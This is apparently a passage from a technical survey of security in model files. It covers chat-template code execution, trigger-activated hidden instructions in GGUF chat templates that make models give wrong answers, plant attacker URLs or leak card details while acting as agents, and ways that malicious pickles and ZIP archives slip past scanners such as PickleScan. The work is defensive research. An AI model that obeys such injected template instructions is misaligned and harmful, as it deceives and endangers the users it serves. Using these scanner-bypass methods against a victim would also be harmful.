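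Most templates use Jinja2, a language originally popular for generating web pages. It has loops, conditions and functions for editing text, which developers need for features such as calls to outside tools. A GGUF file stores the template under the name `tokenizer.chat_template`, and the program running the model applies it before every reply. Models in safetensors or PyTorch format usually have the same kind of template in a separate text file.

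A Jinja2 template can look up the attributes of the Python objects it receives. Unless this access is restricted, the template can follow attributes from a harmless object to a function that runs operating-system commands. In 2024, the researcher Patrick Peng found that llama-cpp-python, a library for using GGUF models from Python, rendered templates without such restrictions. A malicious file could therefore run any code with the user's permissions (CVE-2024-34359).

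Version 0.2.72 of the library fixed the flaw in May 2024 by rendering templates in a sandbox that blocks access to dangerous attributes. Programs written in C++, such as llama.cpp, use a restricted renderer that does not use Python. Düzgün notes that the usual attacks of this kind do not work on it.

### Chat templates that add hidden instructions

A sandbox stops a template from running commands, but the template must still be able to write text that the model will read, so an attacker can use it to add instructions. Fogel (2025) demonstrated this for Pillar Security in *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level*, using Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. The altered template did nothing during ordinary conversation, but when a user asked for a web page, it made the model include a malicious script, without any change to the weights.

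Fogel also found that Hugging Face displayed the template from only the first GGUF file in a repository. Repositories often offer the same model at several levels of compression, so an attacker could put a clean template in the first file and altered ones in the rest. Hugging Face replied that this was a display issue and not a vulnerability. LM Studio, a popular program for running models locally, said users were responsible for choosing models they trust.

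Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, measured how reliably such instructions work. Their altered templates check the user's latest message for a trigger phrase. If *T* is the original template, *m* the conversation and *p* the hidden instruction, the altered template *T′* produces

*T′(m)* = *p* followed by *T(m)*, if the latest user message contains the trigger;

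*T′(m)* = *T(m)*, otherwise.

The instruction is a system message placed before any the operator has written. Without the trigger, the model receives exactly the same text as it would from the original template, so ordinary testing does not reveal the instruction.

The researchers tested eighteen models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 500 inputs for each combination of template (clean or altered) and trigger (present or absent). In one experiment, the inputs were factual questions, the trigger was "please answer precisely", and the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers.

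The models averaged 89.6% correct with the clean template and no trigger. The trigger alone or the altered template alone changed this by an average of 1.7 percentage points, but the two together reduced accuracy to 14.8%. Models often gave fluent answers with one wrong detail. For instance, when asked what Nikola Tesla's father had planned for his son, one model said he wanted him to become a doctor, when the correct answer was a priest.

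In a second experiment, models were instructed to include a web address chosen by the attacker. They included it in about 90% of triggered replies when told to make it visible, 81% when told to hide it in a comment and 67% when told to encode it. The address never appeared in the other three conditions. Three models gave similar results on four programs for running models, which makes sense because all four apply the template before passing the text to the model.

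An attack can do more harm when the model is an agent, meaning it can take actions with software tools. The researchers ran 3,868 test episodes on two standard sets of agent tasks. On one of them, AgentDojo, the attacker's goal was achieved in 61% of triggered episodes for Mistral-8B and 69% for GPT-OSS-20B, but only 19% for Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B rarely refused the hidden instruction. When the attack failed, the model had usually either concentrated on the user's task or run out of space for its reasoning. Without the trigger, the attack succeeded in at most 0.8% of episodes for any model.

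One defence, which warns the model against following injected instructions, cut the attack's success rate for Mistral-8B on the second set of tasks from 83% to 36%, though it also left the model unable to complete any ordinary task. Fogel and colleagues' claim that their attack bypassed every defence they tested is therefore too strong. The other defences made little difference, since they examine messages and documents that arrive from outside, and the template's instruction reaches the model as part of its trusted setup.

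The researchers also attacked two widely used agents. A browsing agent sent a shopper's card details to the attacker while completing the purchase normally, and a coding agent added a malicious script to a web application. Both attacks worked in every triggered trial, but there were only four trials for the browsing agent and five for the coding agent.

A second paper, *BadTemplate* (2026), applies the same method to models that classify text. The template adds the attacker's instruction to the system message. Real attackers have used this method too. In November 2026, Düzgün found models on Hugging Face whose templates responded to a trigger phrase with instructions for any agent with command-line access to download and run a script.

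Such a template can lead to code execution, but the model or the user has to carry out the final step. It uses the same loops and conditions as a legitimate template, so there is no technical reason for a renderer to reject it. When Fogel and colleagues uploaded altered models to Hugging Face, the site's scans raised no warning. To detect such a template, a scanner would have to judge the meaning of the text that the template adds.

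### A memory error in a file without code

An attacker can also use a GGUF file that has no template, by giving false sizes in its tensor table. Ollama, a popular program for running language models locally, had a flaw of this kind, CVE-2026-7482, until version 0.17.1. It appeared when Ollama created a new model from an uploaded GGUF file and converted the weights to a lower precision.

In the attack The Hacker News describes, the uploaded file declared a tensor far larger than the data it contained. During the conversion, Ollama used the declared size without checking it and read past the end of the file's data in memory. It wrote that extra memory into the new model as if it were weights. The extra memory could include passwords for online services, system messages and other users' conversations. The attacker could then have Ollama send the new model to a server under their control.

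Ollama is written in Go, which normally prevents such reads, but the conversion code used a feature that turns this protection off. The flaw probably affected more than 300,000 servers and scored 9.1 out of 10 for severity. Ollama does not require a login by default, so an attacker who could reach a server over the network could upload the file directly, without the server's owner downloading anything.

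This file names no functions, so no list of forbidden functions would catch it. A scanner can detect the problem by calculating where each tensor should end and comparing that with the file's length. It must do this before reading the data, or the file may exploit the scanner in the same way.

### Triggers and safeguards by format

The table gives the protections in recent versions of each loader. Users of older versions may have none of them.

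| Format | Risky element | When it takes effect | Loader safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keras .keras | Lambda bytecode and named Python objects | Loading or inference | Safe mode, with limits on imports since version 3.9 |
| Keras .h5 | Lambda bytecode and named Python objects | Loading or inference | Safe mode, but only since version 3.11.3 |
| Keras weights in HDF5 | References to other files on the computer | Loading | Recent versions refuse external links and virtual datasets |
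| SavedModel | Graph operations that read or write files | Inference, possibly loading | None; TensorFlow treats models as programs |
| TorchScript | Program code that can use PyTorch's operators | Inference, sometimes loading | Weights-only torch.load refuses the format; torch.jit.load accepts it |
| ONNX | Custom operators | Usually inference | The operator's code must already be installed |
| ONNX | Paths to external data | Loading | The specification forbids paths to parent folders; loaders must enforce this |
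| GGUF | Code in a chat template | Rendering of the template | Sandboxed or restricted renderer |
| GGUF | Hidden instructions in a chat template | Every reply, or only after a trigger | None; the renderer accepts them as ordinary text |
| GGUF | False tensor sizes | Parsing or conversion | Size checks, which Ollama lacked before version 0.17.1 |
| safetensors | Malformed header | Parsing | The declared tensors must fill the data area exactly |

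## How a tool works out which format a file is in

Each format has its own dangerous elements, so a scanner has to know the format before it can look for them.

### What a file's name can tell

Developers use the extension .bin for almost any binary data. Besides pickles and PyTorch archives, a .bin file on a model hub may be a safetensors file or raw numbers with no header. Promptfoo's documentation for its scanner, ModelAudit, also lists ONNX models and the weights files of OpenVINO, Intel's software for running models. Other extensions are ambiguous too. A .ckpt file may come from PyTorch or JAX, Google's library for numerical computing, and a .keras file may be a ZIP archive or an HDF5 file.

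Many loaders ignore a file's name. If a program passes a file called notes.txt to torch.load, PyTorch examines the content and treats it like any other model. Keras, however, uses the extension to choose between its two formats.

A scanner that relies on file names can therefore skip a file that a loader will open. Until version 0.0.23, PickleScan relied on extensions and so failed to detect some hidden files (CVE-2025-1889), according to Sonatype, the software security company that reported the flaw.

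### Signatures at known positions

The table gives signatures in hexadecimal, which writes each byte as two digits from 00 to FF. Positions count from zero.

| Format | Signature | Position |
|---|---|---|
| ZIP, first stored file | 50 4B 03 04 ("PK" and two more bytes) | 0 |
| ZIP, pointer to the index | 50 4B 05 06 | Within the last 65,557 bytes |
| GGUF | 47 47 55 46 ("GGUF") | 0 |
| HDF5 | 89 48 44 46 0D 0A 1A 0A (includes "HDF") | 0, 512, 1,024, 2,048 and so on, doubling |
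| NumPy .npy | 93 4E 55 4D 50 59 (ends in "NUMPY") | 0 |
| Pickle, protocols 2 to 5 | 80, then 02, 03, 04 or 05 | 0 |
| PyTorch's older layout | 80 02 8A 0A 6C FC 9C 46 F9 20 6A A8 50 19 2E | 0 |
| TAR, an archive format | 75 73 74 61 72 ("ustar") | 257 |
| gzip, a compression format | 1F 8B | 0 |

The fifteen bytes in the PyTorch row are the short pickle that opens a file in PyTorch's pre-1.6.0 layout. Ten of them hold the identifying number, which PyTorch's *Source code for torch.serialization* defines as 0x1950a86a20f9469cfc6c. The number's bytes appear in reverse order because pickle stores the lowest byte first. The second byte is 02 because PyTorch uses pickle protocol 2 by default.

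Long signatures seldom occur by accident, but pickle's is only two bytes long. Four of the 65,536 possible pairs match it, so about one in 16,384 files of random bytes would look like a pickle. A match is therefore a reason to try a parser, but it does not prove the format. *Magika* (Fratantonio, Invernizzi and colleagues, 2024), a paper on identifying files, gives the example of Windows programs, which all start with the letters MZ. A text file can start with those letters too.

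Checking only the first few bytes can also miss a format. Many ZIP readers locate the index from the end of the file and accept other data before the archive, but PyTorch's loader treats a file as a ZIP archive only if it begins with the ZIP signature. HDF5 also allows a block of unrelated data at the start, so its signature can be in one of several positions.

### Formats without a signature

Pickle protocols 0 and 1 predate the version marker, so files that use them start with their first instruction. Python's loader accepts these files, and it does not require the marker in newer pickles either. Without its marker, the `print` example would start with the letter c, the GLOBAL opcode, followed by "builtins".

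A scanner has to try reading such a file as a pickle to recognise it. Of the 256 possible byte values, 68 are opcodes, so about a quarter of random bytes would be valid opcodes. Several opcodes are ordinary letters, so a text file may look like a pickle for a few bytes. The evidence gets stronger as the scanner reads on, because each opcode must be followed by the right kind of data and the stack must hold the items it needs.

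ONNX files and the saved_model.pb file in a SavedModel both use Protocol Buffers, or protobuf, Google's general format for structured data. A protobuf file is a series of numbered fields and does not name the format it belongs to. Before each field comes a tag, which for low field numbers is a single byte:

tag = 8 × field number + type code

The type code is 0 for an integer and 2 for text or a nested structure. ONNX and SavedModel both store a version number in field 1, so files in both formats usually start with the tag 08. Field 2 has the tag 18, or 12 in hexadecimal, and holds the name of the exporting program in ONNX and a computation graph in SavedModel. The two kinds of file can therefore start with nearly the same bytes.

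ONNX and SavedModel files both usually start with the byte 08, but a scanner can tell them apart by reading further. ONNX puts its graph in field 7, which the SavedModel format does not define. The opening 08 is not guaranteed in either format, because protobuf allows fields in any order.

Safetensors has no signature, but the start of the file must meet several conditions. The first eight bytes give the length of the header, which can be no more than 100 million bytes and must fit inside the file. The ninth byte must be an opening brace, "{". If these conditions hold, the scanner parses the header and checks that every entry has a data type, a shape, and start and end positions for its data. Raw weights might meet one of these conditions by chance, but they would almost never meet all of them.

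A .bin file of raw numbers contains nothing that identifies its format, so a scanner can conclude that it is probably raw weights only after ruling out the other formats. The file's size may help, since a file of 4-byte numbers must have a size divisible by four.

### Telling ZIP archives apart

PyTorch, TorchScript, Keras and NumPy all produce ZIP archives with the same first four bytes, as do Microsoft Word and the tools that build Android apps. To tell them apart, a scanner reads the archive's index and looks for files characteristic of each format. General-purpose tools use the same method. For example, the Python library chardet, which identifies text encodings and file types, treats a file named META-INF/MANIFEST.MF as a sign of a Java program, according to its documentation page *Supported MIME Types*.

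| Type of archive | Characteristic members |
|---|---|
| PyTorch | data.pkl, but not constants.pkl |
| TorchScript | data.pkl and constants.pkl |
| Early TorchScript | model.json, in some versions with attributes.pkl |
| PyTorch model archive | Python code files and pickles |
| Keras .keras | config.json, metadata.json and model.weights.h5 |
| NumPy .npz | Files ending in .npy |
| skops | schema.json |

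The PyTorch and TorchScript entries follow the rules of Fickling, an analysis tool for pickle-based files. Trail of Bits' *Relishing new Fickling features for securing ML systems* (2024) lists eight formats that people call "a PyTorch file". Six are ZIP archives, one is a TAR archive from PyTorch's earliest versions, and one is the older layout of stacked pickles. The tool's package page, *Fickling*, listed the same eight in November 2026.

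Fickling's names for these formats can mislead. "PyTorch v1.3" is the ordinary ZIP layout, which torch.save did not use by default until PyTorch 1.6.0. "TorchScript v1.4" is "TorchScript v1.3" with an added file named `version`, which must contain a number no lower than 2.

The distinctions matter because different loaders read different formats. Trail of Bits found that torch.load parses four of the eight formats: the ordinary ZIP layout, TorchScript v1.4, stacked pickles and the old TAR archive. TorchServe, a program for running PyTorch models on a server, uses the model archive format instead. Fickling also recognises obsolete formats because other programs may still open them.

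PyTorch's *Detect TorchScript archives in torch.load* describes a change that added a similar check to the loader. If an archive contained a file named constants.pkl, torch.load passed the archive to torch.jit.load instead of loading it itself, and warned the user to call that function directly.

A scanner should use these names to label the archive, not to choose which members to read, because an archive with a normal data.pkl may contain a second pickle under another name. According to its documentation, *modelaudit-picklescan*, a pickle scanner that Promptfoo extracted from ModelAudit, identifies a PyTorch archive by its metadata and pickle members, including hidden ones, then combines the findings from all the pickles into one report.

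### A detection procedure

The following procedure combines these checks for one file:

1. Record the name and size, but do not choose a format from the name.
2. Read a few kilobytes from the start of the file and 65,557 bytes from the end, or the whole file if it is smaller.
3. Compare these bytes with every signature and keep all the matches as candidates.
4. Test for pickles without a version marker, protobuf files and safetensors. Add any format that fits to the candidates.
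5. Run each candidate's parser on the start of its content. Drop the candidate if the parser fails there, but keep a pickle if the parser has already met an opcode that can look up or call a function.
6. If a candidate is a container, list its members and use them to identify the type of archive. Then put every member through the procedure from step 1. Do the same with decompressed data and with any pickle nested inside another.
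7. Stop at a fixed depth of nesting and record anything left unopened.
8. If several candidates remain, run all their parsers in full, combine the findings and report that the format is ambiguous. If none remains, report the format as unknown and the result as inconclusive.
9. Compare the result with the extension and report any conflict.

Step 5 makes an exception for pickles because, as with the `print` example, a call takes effect even if loading later fails. The exception produces some false candidates. For instance, a text file whose first line is "config" would parse as an instruction to fetch something from a module named "onfig". The tool keeps such candidates because dropping a real pickle could hide a payload, while checking a false one takes a little time and perhaps raises a false alarm.

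Step 7 needs a depth limit because archives can contain other archives. A ZIP file can even contain an exact copy of itself, and a scanner without a limit would never finish unpacking it. ModelAudit lets users set the depth for ZIP files. By default, modelaudit-picklescan follows pickles hidden in encoded text through two levels. Legitimate models rarely need much nesting, so a low limit should leave few of them with an inconclusive result.

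Several candidates can remain at step 8 because some files, called polyglots, are valid in more than one format. Trail of Bits made one by placing a PyTorch model archive after a file of stacked pickles. A pickle reader stops before it reaches the archive, while a ZIP reader finds the archive by searching from the end of the file. Fickling reported that the file was most likely stacked pickles but could also be a model archive.

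Safetensors files could once be polyglots as well. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), an audit of the safetensors library, found that the loader did not properly check the header against the amount of data in the file. An attacker could append a ZIP archive or a Keras model so that two programs would load different models from the same file. The developers have since fixed this.

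Running only the most likely parser is not enough when the program that will open the file is unknown, as it often is. A scanner on a public hub has to allow for every program that might open the file. A company that loads models only with torch.load can run fewer parsers, provided its scanner identifies formats exactly as PyTorch does. According to JFrog, PickleScan must meet this condition to work at all, since any difference from PyTorch's reading may let a payload through.

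### One .bin file, step by step

Suppose a file named model.bin is 4,000,648 bytes long and starts with these ten bytes:

80 02 00 00 00 00 00 00 7B 22

At step 3, the first two bytes match the signature of pickle protocol 2. The end of the file contains no pointer to a ZIP index, and no other signature matches.

Step 4 tests for safetensors by reading the first eight bytes as a header length, lowest byte first. The byte 80 is 128 in decimal, and the 02 after it adds 2 × 256, which makes 640. A 640-byte header would fit in the file, and the ninth byte, 7B, is an opening brace, so safetensors becomes the second candidate. Protobuf is ruled out because the fourth byte would have to be the tag of a field numbered zero, which protobuf forbids.

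At step 5, the pickle parser accepts the version marker and then fails on the byte 00, which is not an opcode. It has found no lookup or call by then, so the scanner drops pickle as a candidate. The safetensors parser reads 640 bytes of valid JSON. The tensors described there occupy 4,000,000 bytes, exactly the number left in the file after the header and the eight bytes before it.

Only safetensors is left. It is not a container, so steps 6 and 7 do not apply, and a .bin extension does not rule it out.

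Safetensors files with headers of 640, 896, 1,152 and 1,408 bytes begin with the signatures of pickle protocols 2, 3, 4 and 5, respectively. Ordinary files can have these header lengths because the safetensors library pads headers to multiples of eight bytes. A scanner that tested for pickle first and stopped at the first match would send these harmless files to the wrong parser.

If model.bin had been a PyTorch archive, the tool would have found data.pkl among its members at step 6 and gone back to step 1 to check that file. There, the same two bytes, 80 02, would have been the start of a real pickle.

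### Routing in ModelAudit and Xray

ModelAudit chooses a scanner mainly by content. For a .bin file, it checks for pickle's version marker, a safetensors header, ONNX's protobuf structure and the ZIP signature. If nothing matches, it treats the file as raw PyTorch tensors and searches the bytes for executable programs, scripts and fragments of code. This search depends on recognising suspicious patterns and cannot follow a pickle's instructions. The documentation lists only the version marker as a sign of pickle in a .bin file, so it is unclear how ModelAudit handles a pickle without one.

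ModelAudit warns the user if a file's extension and magic bytes disagree. When scanning a remote folder, it can save time by downloading only files with relevant extensions. According to *ModelAudit*, the scanner's package page, it filters cautiously for container formats and formats whose headers need checking, to avoid skipping misnamed files. It recognises RAR archives but cannot open them, and reports them as unsupported instead of leaving them out of the results.

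Users can undo some of this routing by choosing which of ModelAudit's 44 scanners to run. To examine a pickle inside a ZIP file, they have to select both the ZIP scanner and the pickle scanner, because the ZIP scanner alone could open the archive but not examine the pickle.

JFrog's Xray identifies a file's format from its header bytes and extension together. Its PyTorch category covers .bin, .pt, .pth and .ckpt files, while .pkl and .dat files count as plain pickles. JFrog does not specify which rule Xray follows when the header and extension conflict. If a tool requires the two to agree, it will miss a renamed model. Accepting either one avoids this, but the tool then has to parse more files that turn out to be something else.

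Xray identifies more model formats than it scans for malicious code. JFrog's *ML Models* lists 24 extensions that Xray supports, but some of them, including .safetensors, .onnx, .keras and .tflite, are not on its list for malicious-code scanning. The same page describes Generic Model Detection, a mode that identifies a model's format for an inventory of software components without scanning for malicious content. Xray may therefore correctly label a model that no scanner has checked for a payload.

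Format coverage also differs widely among open-source scanners. In *Open-Sourcing ModelAudit*, Chhabria counted about four format categories for PickleScan, eight for Protect AI's ModelScan and at least 42 for ModelAudit in March 2026. Chhabria works on ModelAudit, and the count includes configuration files and general archives as well as models. Fickling covers only pickle and PyTorch files. It ignores their extensions and works directly on the pickle bytes.

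### Magika's learned classifier

Google's Magika identifies files with a small neural network instead of written rules. The version that Fratantonio and colleagues describe reads 512 bytes each from the beginning, middle and end of a file, ignoring blank space at either end. The network turns these 1,536 bytes into a probability for each of 113 file types. Magika's running time hardly depends on file size, which helps with model files of many gigabytes.

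Magika returns a specific file type only if the probability for that type reaches a set threshold. Each type has its own threshold because a probability of 0.80, for example, was enough to identify a web page reliably but not a PDF. The researchers chose the thresholds to aim for 99% precision, meaning that 99% of the files given a label really belong to that type. If no type reaches its threshold, Magika returns a generic label for text or unknown data, which a scanner can treat as inconclusive.

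The researchers trained the network on 24 million files and tested it on another 1.2 million. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision with recall, the share of files of a type that the tool finds:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Magika's average F1 score was 99%, compared with 88% for the best older tool, even counting only the types that tool supported. Most of the improvement came from text formats, but Magika also scored 99% on generic ZIP archives, compared with 77% for TrID and 56% for the Unix program `file`, which both rely on signatures.

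None of the 113 types was a model format, so the best available label for a PyTorch model was ZIP archive. Google's *Announcing Magika 1.0* (2025) reports support for more than 200 types, including PyTorch, ONNX, HDF5 and both NumPy formats. The additions it highlights do not include GGUF or safetensors. The project's page, *Magika*, reports average precision and recall of about 99% for the larger set, and a processing time of about 5 milliseconds per file. These averages do not show how well Magika separates a PyTorch model from other ZIP archives.

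The 99% score was also measured on ordinary files. To avoid mislabelled examples, the researchers left out VirusTotal samples that any antivirus program had flagged as malicious. They acknowledge that an attacker could alter a file to mislead the network, which is public, although it might be difficult to keep the file usable. Magika also returns only one type per file, so it cannot report that a polyglot is valid in more than one format.

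Google uses Magika to route files from Gmail and other services to specialised scanners. Magika processes hundreds of billions of samples a week, and running every scanner on every file at that scale would take too much computation. A model scanner has far fewer formats to consider, so it can add Magika's result to the candidates at step 4 and still run every parser that the other checks indicate.

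## When the scanner and the loader read the same file differently

A scanner can identify a file's format correctly and still miss content that the loader will read. Its result is evidence about what loading the file will do only if the scanner examined every byte the loader will act on and interpreted those bytes the same way. A difference in how the scanner and loader interpret the same bytes is called a parser disagreement, and an attacker who knows of one can put a payload where only the loader will find it.

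When the scanner and the loader read a file differently, the scanner sometimes stops with an error, which at least leaves a trace. In other cases, it finishes normally and reports the file as clean, so nobody has a reason to look further.

### Renamed, damaged and hidden pickles

PickleScan, the open-source tool that Hugging Face runs on uploads, has had several flaws of this kind, all since fixed. One was that it chose a parser by file extension. JFrog's *PickleScan Bypass via File Extension Mismatch* (2025) describes how PickleScan failed to scan a plain pickle named model.bin (CVE-2025-10155). PyTorch uses the .bin extension, so PickleScan ran its PyTorch parser, which failed because the file was not in a PyTorch layout. PickleScan then returned an error without trying its ordinary pickle parser. When the same file was named model.pkl, PickleScan warned of a dangerous import.

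torch.load ignores the file's name. In the source code of an older PyTorch version, it unpickles the first object in any file that is neither a ZIP nor a TAR archive, and only then checks whether that object is the number that identifies PyTorch's older file layout. Without weights-only mode, any function calls in a plain pickle have already run by the time torch.load reports that the file is corrupt.

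PickleScan 0.0.31 fixed the flaw. Fluid Attacks' *Lack of data validation In picklescan* recommends that scanners also parse every file as a plain pickle, whatever its extension and whether or not the PyTorch parser succeeds.

The same release fixed a problem with damaged ZIP archives (CVE-2025-10156). A ZIP archive stores a checksum for each file, a short number calculated from the file's contents, which lets a program detect corruption. PickleScan relied on Python's zipfile module, which raises an error if a checksum is wrong. According to JFrog's *PickleScan Bypass via ZIP file bad CRC* (2025), this error ended the scan of the whole archive, including any intact files. PyTorch often skips the checksum test, as GitLab's *CVE-2025-10156* (2025) notes, so it could load an archive that PickleScan had not examined.

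JFrog demonstrated this with a non-malicious file, a public model from Jina AI whose archive has a bad checksum. MITRE's *PickleScan Security Bypass via Bad CRC in ZIP Archive* (2025), the official record of the flaw, links to the model's Hugging Face page as an example of a failed scan. JFrog believes PickleScan should have warned about the checksum and scanned whatever it could still read.

Sonatype's *CVE-2025-1889* describes a mismatch between PickleScan and torch.load that produced no error. PickleScan parsed only the files in an archive that had a usual pickle extension. torch.load normally reads data.pkl but has an option to read a different pickle from the archive. An attacker could give a second pickle an unusual extension and make data.pkl call torch.load again with that option. PickleScan would examine data.pkl, skip the second pickle and report the model as safe.

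Sonatype recommended parsing every file in the archive, recognising pickles by their first bytes and treating calls to torch.load as dangerous. The bytes it gives, 80 05, identify only protocol 5 pickles, while PyTorch uses protocol 2 by default, so parsing every file is more reliable. Sonatype's advisory lists 0.0.22 as the fixed version. Sonatype's *Bypassing picklescan*, which covers this flaw and three others, says 0.0.23 fixes all four.

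Two of those other flaws also concerned ZIP archives. In one, a file's name in the archive's index differed from its name in the header next to its data. PickleScan stopped with an error, but PyTorch loaded the model, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-1944* (2025). GitLab's *CVE-2025-1945* (2025) reports a similar result for altered flag bits (settings in the ZIP headers).

Corgea's *Zip Exploit Crashes Picklescan But Not PyTorch* recommends a more tolerant ZIP parser for the first of these. PickleScan's developers apparently wrote one, because MITRE's record places the later checksum flaw in a file named relaxed_zipfile.py. That parser still stopped at a checksum fault that PyTorch ignored, and a scanner fixed one fault at a time remains vulnerable to other faults that the loader tolerates.

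Other scanners have similar gaps. Liu and colleagues tested four scanners against 22 loading routes they had identified, and all four missed 19. Seven of nine faults designed to interrupt a scan also defeated all four.

### The broken pickles on Hugging Face

In January 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two Hugging Face repositories containing malicious PyTorch models that the site's scans had not marked as unsafe. Each pickle began with a payload that adapted to the operating system and opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets a remote attacker run commands on the victim's computer. ReversingLabs named the technique nullifAI.

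The models used 7z compression instead of ZIP, which ReversingLabs considers the likely reason PickleScan did not flag them. But torch.load cannot open 7z archives either, so a victim would have had to unpack the files some other way before the payload could run. The uploader also had not tried to imitate a popular model. ReversingLabs thought the uploads looked more like a test of the method than an attack on real users.

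The pickles inside were also broken. An error shortly after the payload prevented Python from rebuilding the rest of the object. To test how this affected scanning, the researchers made a harmless pickle that creates a text file when loaded. PickleScan flagged it. When they made the pickle invalid by adding a single byte near the end, PickleScan reported an error and did not mention the dangerous function. Python also reported an error when loading the broken pickle, but only after creating the text file.

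PickleScan checked that a pickle was valid before it looked for dangerous functions, but Python runs a pickle as it reads it. A scanner therefore has to record each function as it finds it and keep that record even if parsing later fails.

Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours of the report and changed PickleScan to detect threats in broken pickles. The two flaws that JFrog published that September arose earlier in the scan, when PickleScan chose a parser or opened the ZIP archive, and stopped the scan before it reached any opcodes.

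### How TorchScript escaped weights-only mode

A loader can also handle a file differently from how its documentation says it will. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) describes a flaw in PyTorch 2.5.1 and earlier that let a model run commands even when the user had turned on weights-only mode. The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity. GitHub's *GHSA-53q9-r3pm-6pq6* (2025) notes that PyTorch's documentation called this mode safe, and that users had turned it on because they knew ordinary loading was dangerous.

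In PyTorch's older source code, torch.load passed TorchScript archives to torch.jit.load before it reached the code that applies weights-only mode, so the restricted interpreter never processed them. PyTorch 2.6.0 added a check at this point that rejects such archives if weights-only mode is on.

In their talk *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters*, Zhou and Song (2025), the engineers who found the flaw, describe noticing that torch.load accepted TorchScript in weights-only mode. This led them to study the TorchScript engine, where they found several vulnerabilities and were eventually able to run arbitrary code. The flaw therefore resulted both from torch.load handing the file to torch.jit.load and from weaknesses in TorchScript.

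PyTorch added the handover before weights-only mode, when torch.load had no restrictions for a TorchScript file to bypass. The developers who later introduced the restrictions placed them after the handover in the code, and the documentation did not mention that TorchScript files were exempt.

A scanner that followed the documentation could have made the same mistake. It might have compared the names in data.pkl with the weights-only allowlist, found them all permitted, and passed an archive whose TorchScript code would run. To discover this, the scanner's developers would have had to read the loader's source code, and to reread it for each version their users run. Version 2.6.0, for example, also refuses PyTorch's old TAR archives in weights-only mode, whereas the older code accepted them.

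### Why ZIP parsers disagree

A ZIP archive describes each file it contains twice, once in a local header just before the file's data and again in an index near the end of the archive. An end record after the index gives the index's position. Astral, the company behind the Python package installer uv, explains that this design encourages two ways of reading. A program can begin at the start and unpack each file as it arrives, which is useful during a download. It can also find the end record first and then follow the index. Both methods produce the same files from a normal archive, but they can produce different files if the archive has any of these features:

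| Feature of the archive | How parsers can differ |
|---|---|
| A file is missing from the index | A parser that starts at the beginning may unpack it; one that follows the index skips it |
| Two files have the same name | The ZIP specification does not say which one to use |
| The index's position is ambiguous | Some parsers count from the start of the archive, others from the end record |
| The archive's comment contains what looks like an end record | A parser searching backwards may mistake it for the real one |

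uv and pip, Python's standard installer, differed in this way (CVE-2025-54368). An attacker could have made a package that installed harmless files with one and malicious files with the other. Comparing the package's cryptographic hash, a fingerprint of its bytes, would not have revealed the attack, because both installers received identical bytes. Astral fixed the problem in uv 0.8.6. It found no sign that anyone had exploited it through PyPI, Python's public package repository.

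*My ZIP isn't your ZIP* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures how common such differences are among ZIP parsers. Its tool, ZipDiff, generates altered ZIP archives, gives each one to 50 parsers written in 19 programming languages, and compares the files they extract. The study identified 14 types of ambiguity, 10 of them previously unknown.

You and colleagues then made sample archives for each type of ambiguity and tested every pair of parsers. In an appendix, they report that 1,221 of the 1,225 pairs disagreed about at least one type. An attacker who knows which scanner and which loader a victim uses therefore has a very good chance of finding an archive that the two read differently. Because the samples were deliberately ambiguous, the result does not show that parsers often disagree about ordinary archives. The researchers used such ambiguous archives to get past email security filters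 and to alter a signed Java program without invalidating its signature.

Large models may need ZIP64, an extension of the ZIP format, because the original format stores sizes and positions as 32-bit numbers, which cannot exceed about 4 gigabytes. ZIP64 adds its own end record and a second record that gives the end record's position. The Python Software Foundation's *PSF-2025-12* (2025) describes how Python's zipfile module ignored the stated position and assumed that the ZIP64 end record came immediately before the record that points to it (CVE-2025-8291). An attacker could therefore make an archive that zipfile read differently from other parsers. The module now checks that the stated position matches the assumed one. The flaw matters for model scanning because PickleScan uses zipfile, while PyTorch has its own ZIP parser.

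### Files valid in two formats

A polyglot file is valid in more than one format, so the scanner and the loader may disagree about which format it is in. *Slippery ZIPs and Sticky Tar-Pits* (Larson, 2025) gives the example of a program with a ZIP archive attached to its end. The operating system reads the file from the start and runs the program, while a ZIP tool reads from the end and opens the archive. Self-extracting archives and some Python applications work this way, so a polyglot is not necessarily malicious.

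The order of a loader's checks determines which content in a model file it loads. torch.load first checks for a ZIP signature at the start of the file, then tries to open the file as a TAR archive, and finally reads it as stacked pickles. Given Trail of Bits' polyglot of stacked pickles and a model archive, torch.load would read the pickles and ignore the archive. A scanner that searched for ZIP archives from the end of the file and stopped at the first one would examine only the part that torch.load ignores.

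A company could also make the opposite mistake, scanning the file as torch.load reads it and then opening it with a program that uses the archive. Each scan would be right about the content it examined but would not cover what the other program reads.

### Using the loader's own parser

A scanner can avoid many disagreements with the loader by calling the same parsing code. For example, PickleScan could use PyTorch's ZIP parser instead of adapting Python's. It would then find the same data.pkl as torch.load, even in an archive with a bad checksum or mismatched names. The change would not cause PickleScan to reject any legitimate file that PyTorch can open.

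A scanner that shares a loader's parsing code matches only that loader, and sometimes only one version of it, as the change to TorchScript in PyTorch 2.6.0 shows. Sharing code therefore helps a public hub less than a company with a single loader. The scanner will also have the same bugs as the shared code, so a file that exploits a memory error in the loader's parser could attack the scanner too.

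A static scanner cannot call Python's loader on a pickle file, because that would run the file. Its developers therefore have to keep a separate parser consistent with Python's. They can test this by giving both parsers the same harmless files, including damaged ones, and comparing how far each one reads. Larson recommends such comparisons for archive parsers, and ZipDiff works this way.

A company can also use the loader itself as the test and accept only models that open in weights-only mode. This rejects far more legitimate files, since Ohayon and colleagues report that the mode refuses 15% of Hugging Face files. In *BC-Breaking Change*, a notice to PyTorch developers, mikaylagawarecki warns that files with NumPy arrays or specialised tensor types load only after the user approves additional names.

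### Scanning under every matching format

Running every parser that fits a file, as in the detection procedure above, would have prevented CVE-2025-10155. It also covers polyglots, whichever program opens them. It takes extra time and raises some false alarms, but does not by itself reject any legitimate files.

The same approach works within a single ZIP archive. A scanner can examine every file that has a local header or an index entry, including both versions of any file that appears twice. Some of this content may be left over from ordinary editing, because a program can delete a file from a ZIP archive by removing only its index entry. A payload in a deleted file would not affect a loader that follows the index, but could affect one that reads the archive from the start. The scanner can report where it found the payload so that the user can judge whether their loader would reach it.

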